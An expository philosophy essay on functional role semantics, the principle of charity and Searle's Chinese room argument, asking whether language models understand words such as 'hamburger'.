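# Functional Role Semantics, the Principle of Charity and Understanding in Artificial Systems

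## The question and the ideas it needs

Functional role semantics, often called conceptual or inferential role semantics, is the view that a symbol or mental state has its meaning because of its role in inference, perception and action. According to the principle of charity, interpreters should prefer the assignment of beliefs and meanings that makes the subject largely right and rational. Philosophers developed both ideas in the twentieth century, mostly with human beings in mind. Both now bear on the debate about whether computer programs that hold conversations understand the words they produce.

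The philosopher John Searle used a story that illustrates the disagreement in *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle 1980), when discussing a program that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. A man orders a hamburger in a restaurant. It arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. Did he eat the hamburger? Suppose someone now gives the story and question to a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. The model replies that the man almost certainly did not eat the hamburger, and adds that people who walk out over burned food have usually left it on the plate.

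A teacher and a cook read the reply. The teacher thinks the model understood the word "hamburger". It had to work out whether the man ate, since that isn't in the story, and a pupil who answered like that would pass a reading test. The cook thinks the model understood nothing, because it has never smelled or eaten a hamburger and has learned only which words tend to follow which.

Asking a model whether it understands does not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports a 2024 exchange in which ChatGPT claimed to understand English words and later agreed that it lacked genuine comprehension. It could also explain the difference between a hamburger and the word "hamburger". The dispute is about whether outputs like these show understanding, so neither the claim nor the denial should count for much.

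### Two questions

The constitutive question is what makes a symbol mean something to a system. For example, what would have to be true of a model for "hamburger" to mean hamburger to it? The evidential question is how an observer can tell what a symbol means to a system.

A ring is gold because of the atomic number of its metal, and a jeweller's acid test only helps to identify it. The teacher and the cook could likewise disagree about what meaning requires or about whether the transcript shows that the model meets the requirement. The cook may hold that meaning takes contact with actual hamburgers, while the teacher holds that good reasoning with the word is enough. That is a disagreement about the constitutive question, and no further transcript will settle it. Or they may agree that good reasoning is what counts, but the cook suspects that the model has met this story before, since it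 has been in print since 1980, and is repeating the usual answer. In that case they should change the story and ask again.

Functional role semantics is an answer to the constitutive question. On this view, "hamburger" means hamburger to a system if the word, or the inner state behind it, has the right functional role: the right things cause it, it leads to the right further states (that this is food, that it can burn), and it produces fitting behaviour.

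Philosophers usually invoke charity to answer the evidential question. Suppose an interpreter with no dictionary is trying to decide whether the model's word "hamburger" means hamburger or umbrella. If it means umbrella, the model believes that umbrellas come in buns and that customers eat them unless the kitchen burns them. If it means hamburger, most of what the model has written is true and follows from the story, so charity favours this interpretation.

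So far charity has been a method of interpretation, but some philosophers give it a larger role. Interpretationism is the view that to have beliefs and meanings is to be correctly interpretable as having them. If that is right, the standards of good interpretation partly determine what a subject believes and means, much as an auction both reveals and helps set the price of a painting. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, lists interpretivist theories alongside inferential-role theories among existing accounts of what gives mental states their content. He also treats radical interpretation, the task of working out a subject's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch, as a forerunner of current attempts to interpret AI systems.

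### The vocabulary

The syntax of a symbol system is the shapes of its symbols and the rules for combining and rewriting them. Its semantics is what the symbols mean. A student who has learned that she may write "A" under any line of the form "A & B" can follow the rule by looking at shapes, without knowing that "&" means "and". Logicians set up formal languages by giving the rules first and the interpretation separately. Searle thought of computer programs as rules of this kind, which is why he argued that running a program could never by itself amount to understanding.

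Reference is the relation between a word and the thing or kind it picks out. "Barack Obama" picks out a man, and "hamburger" picks out a kind of food. Content is what a state or symbol is about or expresses; a belief's content is what must be the case for the belief to be true. Two expressions can have the same reference but different content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) shows this with an example from W. V. Quine. If the animals with hearts are exactly the animals with kidneys, then "animal with a heart" and "animal with a kidney" pick out the same creatures. Yet someone can be certain that every animal with a heart has a heart without having any opinion about kidneys.

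A propositional attitude is a state, such as belief or desire, that is directed at a proposition. The customer believes that his hamburger is burned, and he may desire that the kitchen make him another. Chalmers allows that we can often predict an AI system's behaviour better from its algorithm alone than from its attitudes, but he thinks it is hard to understand the system without knowing which attitudes it has to which propositions. If we know only that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system, we can't tell whether it represents that it should kill humans or that it should not. Even if we know the whole proposition, it might be a goal, a prediction or a supposition. Chalmers also proposes a less loaded vocabulary. A thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims at 70, and he calls these states "generalized propositional attitudes", which do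 not require a mind. This vocabulary lets an engineer talk about a model's goals without claiming that it has a mind, but it is less help to the teacher, who claimed that the model understood.

Intentionality is the philosopher's word for aboutness, and it has no special connection with intending to do something. The word "hamburger" on a menu is about hamburgers only because people read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. A hungry customer's thought about hamburgers has original intentionality, since it seems to be about them whether or not anyone interprets it. The cook can use this distinction to argue that the model's sentences are about hamburgers only in the way the menu is. Searle took this view of computers in general. Daniel Dennett rejected the distinction. He held that all intentionality is derived, including our own, and that we attribute it to people and machines alike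 because doing so lets us predict what they will do. Another group of Searle's critics ties aboutness to causal connections with the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their point with a photograph of Alan Turing, which is of Turing even if the person looking at it takes him for somebody else. If a program's states are causally connected to hamburgers in a similar way, they could be about hamburgers without a reader, and an interpreter could get them wrong.

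Metasemantics is the account of which facts give a symbol its meaning. The claim that "+" means addition is semantic. Chalmers gives an example of a metasemantic claim, that "+" means addition because of how a community uses the sign. The constitutive question is the metasemantic question asked about a particular system.

Much of the dispute over language models is metasemantic, even where it looks like a dispute about engineering. Some critics call the models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by their statistics and have no access to meaning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this argument works only within an externalist metasemantics, which ties meaning to things outside the speaker. On an internalist metasemantics, relations among words or concepts can be enough. For example, part of what makes a concept the concept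 of a dog is that one may infer "animal" from "dog". But the paper doubts that the patterns inside a language model resemble the inferences that such theories describe. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends the position in its title and addresses functional role semantics as an objection. For the sake of argument, it grants the view for logical words such as "and", but "hamburger" is a harder case because it refers to something.

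Functionalism holds that any mental state, such as a pain or a belief, is the kind of state it is because of the role it plays, whatever it consists of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately crude example. Pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. Some kind of neural activity may play this role in humans. If something else played it in a Martian made of silicon, the Martian would be in pain too.

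Functionalism and functional role semantics are easily confused. Functionalism concerns what makes a state a belief rather than a desire or a pain, while functional role semantics concerns what makes it a belief about hamburgers rather than umbrellas. A philosopher can accept functionalism and still think that a belief gets its content from something other than its functional role, such as causal links between the belief and hamburgers.

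### What a language model is, and why it is opaque

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers that locates it in a space of many dimensions. The vectors then pass through the layers of a neural network. Most current systems use a Transformer, a network that compares the tokens in a passage with one another. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle 2024) gives the example of "play", which gets one vector in "the children play" and another in "theatrical play". The network computes these vectors using its weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next, and the numbers it produces while processing a particular text are called activations. It then assigns a probability to every possible next token; after "the cat sat on the", "mat" should get a high probability. During training, the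 network makes such predictions over an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. To write, the system picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Developers then train the network further, often on human judgments of its answers, so that its output follows their guidelines. Schüle thinks this later training leaves the model's semantic abilities largely unchanged, though he notes that others disagree.

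People may be talking to more than this network. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe systems that consist of a model and a "harness", code that writes prompts, calls outside tools and keeps track of state. Many models also process images. So the cook's point holds for the smell and taste of hamburgers, but some models have processed many pictures of them.

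Nobody writes down the rules by which the trained network gets from the restaurant story to its answer. Anyone with access to the network can read every weight and activation, which is far more than neuroscientists can do with a brain. But no label marks any of these numbers as having to do with hamburgers, and a single concept may be spread over many units, each of which contributes to many concepts. The training task also reveals little about how the network reaches its answer. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, stress that a network can predict the next token in very different ways. It can store fragments of its training text, rely on shallow correlations, or form internal structures that track what the text is about, and one model may do all of these on different tasks.

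Researchers have made some progress in sorting the numbers. Chalmers discusses work from 2024 that re-encoded activations of the model Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million units, in the hope that each would correspond to one recognisable feature. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, and Claude itself did the interpreting. Such units at best give concepts, whereas the teacher and the cook would want to know what the model believes about the man and his dinner. Chalmers concluded in 2025 that researchers know the algorithm almost fully but have no broad and reliable technique for working out a system's propositional attitudes from it. This is the kind of opacity at issue, where all the facts are available but nobody knows how to interpret them. An interpreter in that position could use a rule such as charity.

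### Four senses of "understanding"

Searle agreed with critics that understanding comes in different degrees and kinds, but replied that his argument needed only clear cases. He understood stories in English, to a lesser degree in French, and less still in German, while his adding machine understood nothing. This is a fair answer about degrees but a weaker one about kinds, because a system might clearly understand in one sense of the word and clearly fail to understand in another. At least four senses are relevant here.

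Competent use is the ability to do with a word what capable speakers do with it, such as answer questions, draw the expected conclusions and follow instructions. It is a matter of performance, and tests can measure it. *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025) distinguishes formal competence, the mastery of linguistic rules and patterns, from functional competence, the use of language to do things in the world. A system can be stronger in one than the other. The early model GPT-2, for example, had a great deal of formal competence but struggled with functional competence.

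Grasp of content requires more than competent use. The system must have states of its own that mean hamburger, and its use of the word must depend on them. Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up each reply in a gigantic table. Such a machine might use words competently, but hardly anyone would credit it with a grasp of their content. Beckmann and Queloz look for something close to grasp of content when they ask whether a model has a single internal representation for many descriptions of one thing, in different wordings and languages.

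Knowing what a word refers to means connecting the word with the thing. Someone may have learned from cookbooks that galangal is a root that resembles ginger and belongs in certain curries, yet be unable to pick it out at a vegetable stall. She has a fair grasp of the content of "galangal", but in one important respect she does not know what the word refers to. Searle described the difference between his English and his Chinese in these terms, saying that in English he knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers.

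Conscious comprehension is the experience of following what someone says. In his later work, Searle tied understanding closely to consciousness. Others separate the two and allow that a program might understand without being conscious, or that a robot might have a dog's consciousness but no language.

A claim that a system does or doesn't understand is too vague to assess until it is clear which of the four senses of "understand" is meant, so this report will name the sense from here on. The teacher has evidence of competent use, which the cook can accept. The cook's complaint about smell and taste concerns knowledge of reference, or perhaps consciousness, and a reading test was never meant to measure either. Their remaining disagreement is about grasp of content, and resolving it depends on whether the right functional role is enough to give a word its meaning.

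## How functional role semantics explains meaning

The teacher's view of the model depends on the claim that a word can get its content from how a system uses it. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, includes in a symbol's role both what does happen and what would happen in other circumstances. Suppose a cook believes that a hamburger is burning and turns off the gas. The belief's role also includes the fact that she would have shouted to a colleague if she had been too far from the stove, and that she would have dropped the belief if she had learned that the smoke came from next door.

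Some causes and effects of a belief have nothing to do with its meaning. Happy thoughts may strengthen a person's immune system, but that is irrelevant to what they are about. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, compares this to the culinary role of herring. Herring may occasionally amuse penguins, but their culinary role includes only the causes and effects that involve human dining. The role that matters for meaning likewise includes only the causal relations that bear on inference, decision and the like.

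These roles belong primarily to whole sentences, because people infer sentences from other sentences. A word's role is its contribution to the roles of the sentences that contain it. Block intends the theory to explain meaning in other terms, so the description of a role cannot rely on meaning. Saying that "hamburger" means hamburger because the system uses it to talk about hamburgers would assume what the theory is supposed to explain.

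Block describes functional role semantics as more of a framework than a theory, because its supporters disagree about which causes and effects make up a role. He calls himself "far from a true believer", and recommends the view for the questions it might answer if someone developed it in detail.

### "And" and "tonk"

The theory is easiest to apply to logical words, since there is no object in the world for "and" to pick out. Logicians describe the use of such a word with an introduction rule, for inferences to sentences that contain it, and an elimination rule, for inferences from them. For "and" the rules are:

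- Introduction: from A and B as separate premises, infer "A and B".
- Elimination: from "A and B", infer A; from "A and B", infer B.

Suppose an engineer finds an unfamiliar sign, ★, in a reasoning program. Whenever the program has accepted two sentences, it is disposed to accept the sentence that joins them with ★ (the introduction rule). Whenever it has accepted "A ★ B", it is disposed to accept A and to accept B (the elimination rule). Assume that these steps never lead from truth to falsehood. Then "A ★ B" is true if A and B are both true, by the introduction rule, and false if either is false, by the elimination rule. This is the truth table for "and", so ★ is a sign for conjunction, whatever its shape and whatever the programmer had in mind. It couldn't mean "or", because "he left" doesn't follow from "he paid or he left".

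The derivation assumed that the program's steps preserve truth. An engineer who assigns ★ the truth conditions that make the program's basic inferences correct is already using a little charity. Block borrows the philosopher Christopher Peacocke's suggestion that the basic inferences are the ones a thinker finds "primitively compelling", meaning compelling in themselves and not derived from some further principle. A logic student who writes "A" under "A & B" only because the textbook permits it may not yet find the inference primitively compelling.

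Block (1986) also describes a logical rule as a pattern of causes and effects inside a system. He writes the system's inner sentences in capitals, as in "FELIX IS A CAT → FELIX IS AN ANIMAL". The arrow means "if ... then" when this sentence interacts with others in certain ways, which can be described without mentioning what the arrow means. Together with "FELIX IS A CAT", it tends to make the system write "FELIX IS AN ANIMAL". Together with "FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL", it tends to stop the system from writing "FELIX IS A CAT" and make it write "FELIX IS NOT A CAT". And if the question "IS FELIX AN ANIMAL?" comes up, it tends to make the system search for "FELIX IS A CAT".

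In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior published an objection to the idea that rules of inference can give a word its meaning. He invented a connective, "tonk", with an introduction rule like that of "or" and an elimination rule like that of "and":

- Introduction: from A, infer "A tonk B".
- Elimination: from "A tonk B", infer B.

The rules for "tonk" let us infer "the man left tonk he ate the hamburger" from "the man left", and then infer "he ate the hamburger" from that. By the same rules, we could infer "he did not eat the hamburger". As Romero Rodríguez notes, the consequence relation only has to be transitive, meaning that we can chain inferences together, for tonk to make every sentence follow. If any set of rules gives a word a meaning, and that meaning makes the rules valid, then adding "tonk" to English makes every argument valid.

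One response is that a logical connective has a meaning only if it has a truth table, and tonk cannot have one. Its introduction rule requires "A tonk B" to be true whenever A is true, and its elimination rule requires it to be false whenever B is false, so it has no consistent value when A is true and B is false. But this response suits critics of functional role semantics better than its supporters, because it judges the rules by truth conditions that don't come from the rules themselves.

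Nuel Belnap's reply in 1962 relied on inference alone. He held that rules define a word only if they meet certain conditions. They must be conservative, which means that adding the word must not create new inferences among sentences that do not contain it. "And" passes, because anyone who joins two sentences and then separates them gets back only the sentences she started with. Tonk fails, because it lets us infer "he ate the hamburger" from "he left". Neither sentence contains "tonk", and we could not make that inference before. The rules must also fix a unique role. If a language had both "&" and ★, and both obeyed the rules for "and", we could infer "A ★ B" from "A & B", or the reverse, so the two signs would be interchangeable. A connective "plonk" whose only rule is that "A plonk B" follows from B fails this test. Both "A or B" and "if A then B" follow from B in ordinary logic, so the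 rule doesn't settle which of them "plonk" means.

On Restall's (2007) description of Belnap's position, the fault lies in how tonk interacts with the inference rules we already endorse, not in tonk by itself. Belnap saw that tonk's rules might be compatible with a different consequence relation. If a reasoner could not chain two inferences together, she could go from "he left" to "he left tonk he ate" but no further. So an engineer who found tonk's two rules in a program would have to look at the rest of the program to tell whether they were ruinous.

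Most philosophers accept that tonk refutes the view that every set of inference rules confers meaning. Button (2015), in *Knot and Tonk*, says that we can legitimately study languages with tonk but must refuse to add it to the languages we use. *Talking with Tonkers* argues, against the consensus, that any collection of inference rules can determine a meaning and that such rules are automatically valid. Anyone who accepts this no longer needs Belnap's conditions, but has to grant that speakers of a language with tonk would be right, in their language, to infer anything from anything. Belnap's reply avoids this consequence and is enough to protect the account of "and".

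### Words that come in groups

Belnap's requirement of conservativeness cannot apply to every word. A useful scientific term creates new inferences among old sentences, which is how it yields predictions. Its rules can also turn out to be false, unlike the rules for "and". The theory needs a different account of such terms, and Block based his on his first physics course.

Block met "energy", "momentum", "acceleration" and "mass" more or less all at once, and nobody defined them for him in words he already knew. He learned how some of the new terms related to each other and to old ones and, above all, how to produce the right numbers in answer to problems. For example, the force on a body equals its mass times its acceleration (f = ma), so a student who knows that a trolley has a mass of 2 kilograms and accelerates at 3 metres per second squared can work out that the force on it is 6 newtons.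 Acceleration can be explained through distance and time, but Block says that neither force nor mass can be defined in the old vocabulary.

The links to old terms matter as much as the equation. "Force equals mass times acceleration" has the same form as "voltage equals current times resistance," so a student who could only multiply and divide the letters would have no more claim to be thinking about force than about voltage. She also needs to connect "force" with pushes and pulls, and "mass" with how hard it is to get a thing moving.

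Block used the example against Jerry Fodor's argument that we can learn a word only by forming a hypothesis about its definition in terms we already have. Since few words have such definitions, Fodor concluded that we must have an innate equivalent for most of them, apparently including "zipper" and "meson". Block replied that we can learn a word by learning to use it, without a definition. Sarnecki (2012), in *Weaving a Web*, argues that this account of learning does not fit Block's own semantics. The account does at least raise a puzzle. If having the concept of force means having a symbol with the full role, a student in her first week does not yet have the concept, so it is hard to say what she is forming hypotheses about.

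### Defining a whole network at once

If we explain "force" by means of "mass" and "mass" by means of "force", we seem to be going in a circle. Frank Ramsey, and later David Lewis, developed a method that avoids this. It starts by writing down the theory in which the new terms occur. A small theory of force, mass and momentum might have four clauses, where the springs pull bodies along a smooth table:

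1. The force on a body equals its mass times its acceleration.
2. The momentum of a body equals its mass times its velocity.
3. A given spring, stretched by a given amount, exerts the same force on any body.
4. A certain metal cylinder has a mass of 1.

Next we replace the new terms with variables and keep the old ones. The result is a single claim that there are quantities x, y and z such that the x on a body equals its y times its acceleration, the z of a body equals its y times its velocity, a given spring stretched by a given amount exerts the same x on any body, and the y of the cylinder is 1. If we call the condition on the three quantities T, we can write this claim as ∃x∃y∃z T(x, y, z), which is the theory's Ramsey sentence. Lewis used the Ramsey sentence to define the new terms. If exactly one trio of quantities satisfies T, then force is the first member of that trio, mass is the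 second and momentum is the third. This defines all three terms at once, and none of the definitions uses any of the three words.

Suppose the stretched spring gives the cylinder an acceleration of 6. The cylinder's y is 1, so the x on it is 6. The same spring, stretched by the same amount, gives a brick an acceleration of 2. The x is 6 again, so the brick's y must be 3. If the brick is moving with a velocity of 5, its z is 15.

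Without the fourth clause, we could double all three quantities, so that the cylinder's y is 2, the brick's y is 6 and the spring's x is 12, and every remaining clause would still hold. Relations among the quantities fix only their ratios, so we need a particular object, the cylinder, to fix the amounts.

To apply this method to meaning instead of physical quantities, a theorist writes a similar theory about the symbols inside a physicist or a program. The theory is that there are symbols x, y and z such that the system gets the value of x by multiplying the value of y by the acceleration it has measured, gives x the same value whenever it detects the same spring at the same stretch, and so on. According to functional role semantics, symbols that satisfy a full enough description of this kind mean force, mass and momentum, even if the program labels them "G17", "G22" and "G31".

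Real speakers make mistakes, so few would satisfy such a description exactly. Block, in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, reports that Lewis therefore required only that a symbol fit most of it. If three inferences are closely linked to the meaning of "if", a symbol may count as meaning "if" when its use conforms to any two of them. Two people can then disagree about the third inference and still be using the same word. Block points out that a looser description is also easier to satisfy, so more than one candidate may fit it.

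It is also unclear which inferences belong in the description of a word's functional role. If one person infers "dangerous" from "tiger" and another doesn't, it is not obvious whether they mean different things by "tiger". If every inference counts, a word's meaning depends on its connections with all other words, a view called holism.

### From perception to action

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* credits Wilfrid Sellars with the first systematic version of the theory. Sellars distinguished three kinds of move that speakers make with language. In a language-entry move, a speaker goes from perceiving something to a sentence or thought. For example, a cook smells smoke and thinks, "The hamburger is burning." In a move within language, she draws a conclusion from that thought, such as "I should take it off the grill." In a language-departure move, she acts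 on that conclusion and takes the hamburger off.

Supporters of the theory think that reliable responses are not enough for meaning, because a smoke alarm responds reliably to smoke but makes no inferences. Someone who has the concept *red* must be able to respond to red things, and must also know that red things are coloured and not blue. The physics student who could only shuffle letters had the opposite problem, because she could make moves within a system of symbols but could not connect the symbols to what she perceived or did.

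Some theorists nevertheless count only the moves within language, and the encyclopedia calls their view "short-armed". Block used the term more broadly. His short-armed roles include the system's inputs and outputs but end roughly at the skin. A person's inputs are stimulations of the senses, and the outputs are movements of the body, or even just signals from the part of the brain that controls movement. The cook's role for "hamburger" would then include the smell in her nose and the motion of her hand, but not the hamburger itself.

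Gilbert Harman's functional roles are long-armed, which means they include things in the external world, such as the hamburger that a thought is about. He held that something is the concept *red* partly because it is involved in perceiving red objects, and the concept *danger* partly because of how it enters into thoughts that affect action. The University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics* reproduces a passage in which he also includes relations to things in the past and future.

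Block counted only what happens inside the body as part of a thought's role, because these "short-armed" roles help explain behaviour. Suppose a lorry is heading towards Block, who believes he is Napoleon. If he thinks "I am in danger of being run over", he will jump. If he thinks "Ned Block is in danger of being run over", he may stand and watch. Both thoughts are about the same man, so what they are about can't explain why he jumps in only one case, but their short-armed roles can. Likewise, two patients who each think "I am Napoleon" have the same delusion in a sense that matters to a psychologist, although their thoughts are about different people. But a short-armed role does not determine whom a thought is about, and Block left that to a separate component of meaning, which makes his view a two-factor theory.

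Block also doubted that Harman's view was really a rival to his own. A person can refer to Aristotle after overhearing a conversation about him, even if she misunderstood most of it. To explain this, Harman would have to extend the role of her word "Aristotle" through the people she overheard, and the people they learned it from, back to Aristotle himself. Block argued that the part of this role outside her skin is just what an ordinary theory of reference describes, and the part inside is a short-armed role. The difference between the two views may be verbal for human beings, who have both parts anyway, but it matters more for a program that has only the inner part. On Block's view, that program could have one component of meaning without the other, while on Harman's it would lack some of the role that gives a word any meaning at all.

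### What a program would need

To satisfy the short-armed version, a program would need the right states between its inputs and outputs, but those states would not have to be connected to actual hamburgers. Even so, a program whose only input is typed text could match at most the parts of a cook's role for "hamburger" that connect sentences to one another, because that role begins partly in the stimulation of her nose and eyes. Block's machine that looks up every reply in a table would also fail, because it has no states that lead to one another as a thinker's beliefs do.

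Block also assumed that thoughts have parts that can recombine, much as words do, and he conceded that his version is false if they don't. He argued that human thoughts have such parts by considering multiplication statements about twelve-digit numbers. A person can think any one of these statements, true or false. Block estimated that the number of them has about forty-six digits, while the number of seconds since the beginning of time has only about eighteen. He couldn't see how anyone could be capable of so many thoughts without a way to build them from parts. On his version, a program would need inner symbols with such parts, in addition to the words on its screen.

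The long-armed version adds connections with the world. A robot with a camera above the grill and an arm to turn the hamburgers would clearly have such connections. It is less clear whether a program has them if it has only processed sentences by people who have seen hamburgers.

Supporters of functional role semantics also disagree about whether a role consists of the inferences a system makes or the ones it ought to make. This choice is independent of how far the role reaches. The causal version defines roles by what the system regularly does, or is disposed to do in actual and possible circumstances. The normative version, which Robert Brandom defends, defines them by which inferences are proper. For example, many people commit the gambler's fallacy at roulette, inferring after five reds in a row that black is now more likely. On the causal version, that inference seems to be part of what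 "likely" means to them, whereas on the normative version it is a mistake about what is likely. Block raised this difficulty and left it open.

Idealising the causal version does not obviously help. Hartry Field defined two sentences as having the same role when they are equally probable given any other sentence. This definition is precise, but Block reports Harman's calculation that reasoning this way with only thirty pieces of evidence requires about a billion conditional probabilities. (Thirty propositions that may each be true or false allow 2³⁰ combinations, a little over a billion.) Nobody keeps track of that many, so a role defined this way is very far from anything that happens in a human head.

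The causal version at least suggests how to test a program. An engineer can change the restaurant story so that the hamburger arrives perfectly cooked and the man leaves a large tip, then see whether the program now concludes that he ate it. She can also alter the program's inner states and observe the effects. One transcript would not be enough, because the program's dispositions include what it would have said about the other stories. The normative version would also require her to show that some standard of correct inference applies to the program. A pocket calculator with a failing battery gives wrong answers, but the standard that makes them wrong seems to come from the people who built the calculator and use it. Brandom would ask whether the program can undertake commitments of its own.

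### What the theory explains

The morning star and the evening star are both the planet Venus. If the meaning of a name were just the thing it refers to, the two names would have the same meaning, and "the morning star is the evening star" would be as uninformative as "the morning star is the morning star". Yet people can understand both names without knowing that the first sentence is true. Functional role semantics has a straightforward answer to this puzzle, which goes back to Gottlob Frege. Someone who doesn't know that the names refer to the same planet may look for the morning star in the east before sunrise and for the evening star in the west after sunset. If she reads that the evening star has a thick atmosphere, she draws no conclusion about the morning star. The two names have different roles in her thinking, so they can differ in meaning while referring to the same planet. This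 answer works especially well for short-armed roles. Long-armed roles would extend to the same planet for both names, so Harman would have to find the difference in how each role connects the name to the planet.

The theory also explains how a word can have meaning when it refers to nothing. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. No such substance exists, so a theory on which a word means whatever typically causes people to use it can't easily explain what the chemists meant. In Ramsey-Lewis terms, nothing satisfies the description of phlogiston, but the word still had a role in how the chemists explained fires and planned experiments. Block uses this to explain the historian Thomas Kuhn's observation that modern scientists can't understand the phlogiston theory without learning parts of the old language. No term in modern chemistry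 has a similar enough role, so they first have to acquire something like the old roles. A long-armed role for "phlogiston" can't include phlogiston itself, but it can include the fires and metals that the chemists handled.

Finally, if meaning depends on role, the material of a system should not matter, just as silicon made no difference to whether the Martian was in pain. In Block's example, a person types 3 + 4 into a calculator, which converts the numbers to 11 and 100 in binary, adds them to get 111, and displays 7. The marks on the keys look nothing like the binary numerals inside the machine. But if we set aside the conversion at each end, "3" and "11" play the same part in the calculation, and Block treats them as having the same computational role. By the same reasoning, a symbol made of voltages in a chip could have the same role as one made of activity in a brain.

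Block argued in 1986 that if a functional account of intentionality is true of human beings, then making a machine functionally equivalent to us is enough to give it contentful states. But full functional equivalence requires much more than good conversation. Block also said that he would settle for a theory of human meaning only, so the theory could be true even if it did not apply to a machine that differed from us. He did not extend the account to experience, and allowed that a being might have all our beliefs, including the belief that it is in pain, and yet feel no pain.

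## Searle's Chinese room and the claim that syntax is not enough

Searle held that a computer could run any program and still understand nothing. The program he discussed in 1980, from Schank's group at Yale, came close to applying functional role semantics. It used "scripts", which represent relations among concepts, a technique that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says is related to conceptual role semantics. A restaurant script might connect ordering with eating and eating with paying, so the program could infer from an unpaid bill that a customer in a story had not eaten his hamburger. Schank claimed that the program understood such stories. Searle used the name "strong AI" for the general view that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states.

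Searle proposed testing a theory of mind by asking what it would be like if our own minds worked as the theory claims. He knew no Chinese, so he imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him how to match symbols in one batch with symbols in another, and which symbols to hand back. He can follow them by looking only at the symbols' shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story" and the third "questions". They call the rules "the program" and the symbols he hands back "the answers".

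In time Searle's Chinese answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, and he answers those equally well. He understands the English stories, but the Chinese ones are "meaningless squiggles" to him, and he has no idea that one is about a hamburger. A computer running the program would have nothing that he lacks, so he concluded that it wouldn't understand the Chinese stories either.

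The Chinese answers show competent use. The man does not grasp the content of the answers, know what the symbols refer to, or experience following the story. But Searle needs the stronger conclusion that nothing else in the room grasps that content either.

### Two arguments

The encyclopedia sets out the narrow argument roughly as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
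2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

The argument depends on what counts as the system that runs the program. The second premise is about Searle, but if the system consists of Searle together with the rules and the paper, his ignorance of Chinese does not show that the system is ignorant of it. Schank had not been clear about this either, since the title of his 1978 paper credited the computer with understanding, while in the text he credited the program.

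Searle gave the wide argument in 1984, and it does not mention a room:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of semantic content nor sufficient for it.
4. So programs by themselves are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them.

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, called the third premise a "simple logical truth". It looks like one if we think of logicians' formal languages, which need a separate interpretation. The example of the physics student whose equation fitted voltage as well as force also supports the premise.

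Functional role semantics, at least in its short-armed version, denies the third premise. The sign ★, for example, meant "and" because of the inferences the program was disposed to make with it. A long-armed theorist can accept the premise for words such as "hamburger", but will add that a program with the right connections to the world has more than syntax. The third premise amounts to saying that the short-armed version is false, so asserting it without independent support does not refute that version.

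The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* reports the usual reading, on which the room supplies this support. The room can do so only if the right roles are present in it and meaning is absent. Georges Rey doubted that the right roles are present, because a system confined to a room is not functionally equivalent to a Chinese speaker who perceives things and acts on them. Searle thought that adding a camera and motors would only give the man more symbols to match. Since Searle claimed that his argument works against any program, his critics may give the room the best program they can imagine and ask whether meaning would still be absent.

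### Who would be doing the understanding

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a larger system that also includes the rules, the stores of Chinese symbols and the paper he uses for his calculations. He doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does.

Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head, and work outdoors instead of in the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. Searle concluded that the system would not understand it either, "because the system is just a part of him".

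This inference is weak. Jack Copeland pointed out that parts of our brains solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, though most people who can catch one could not solve a tensor equation. A part of a person can evidently do things that the person can't. Understanding may be different, but Searle would have to give a reason for thinking so.

Searle considered whether the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He said the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one "knows only that 'squiggle squiggle' is followed by 'squoggle squoggle'". But that is what the man knows about the Chinese symbols. If the Chinese subsystem knows anything, its knowledge should appear in its answers, and it answers in Chinese that the customer did not eat the hamburger. The two sides disagree about whether this answer expresses knowledge.

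Searle also complained that the systems reply begs the question because it assumes without argument that the system understands. This is a fair objection to anyone who uses the reply to prove that programs understand. But a critic of the third premise needs only the weaker claim that the system might understand, since Searle argues that no program could ever be enough. Shaffer (2009) similarly argues in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room* that Searle relies on a very strong claim about what is possible, one that is unproved and "highly questionable".

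Searle also objected to the systems reply that a stomach processes information at some level of description, so if input, output and a program in between were enough for understanding, stomachs might understand too. The systems reply may be vulnerable to this if it doesn't specify which programs matter. Functional role semantics does specify this, and stomachs don't qualify. No state of a stomach combines with the information that a hamburger was burned to produce the conclusion that the customer didn't eat it, or would have produced a different conclusion if the hamburger had been good. Searle would reply that the Chinese symbols count as information only because people outside the room interpret them, which is an objection about computation in general.

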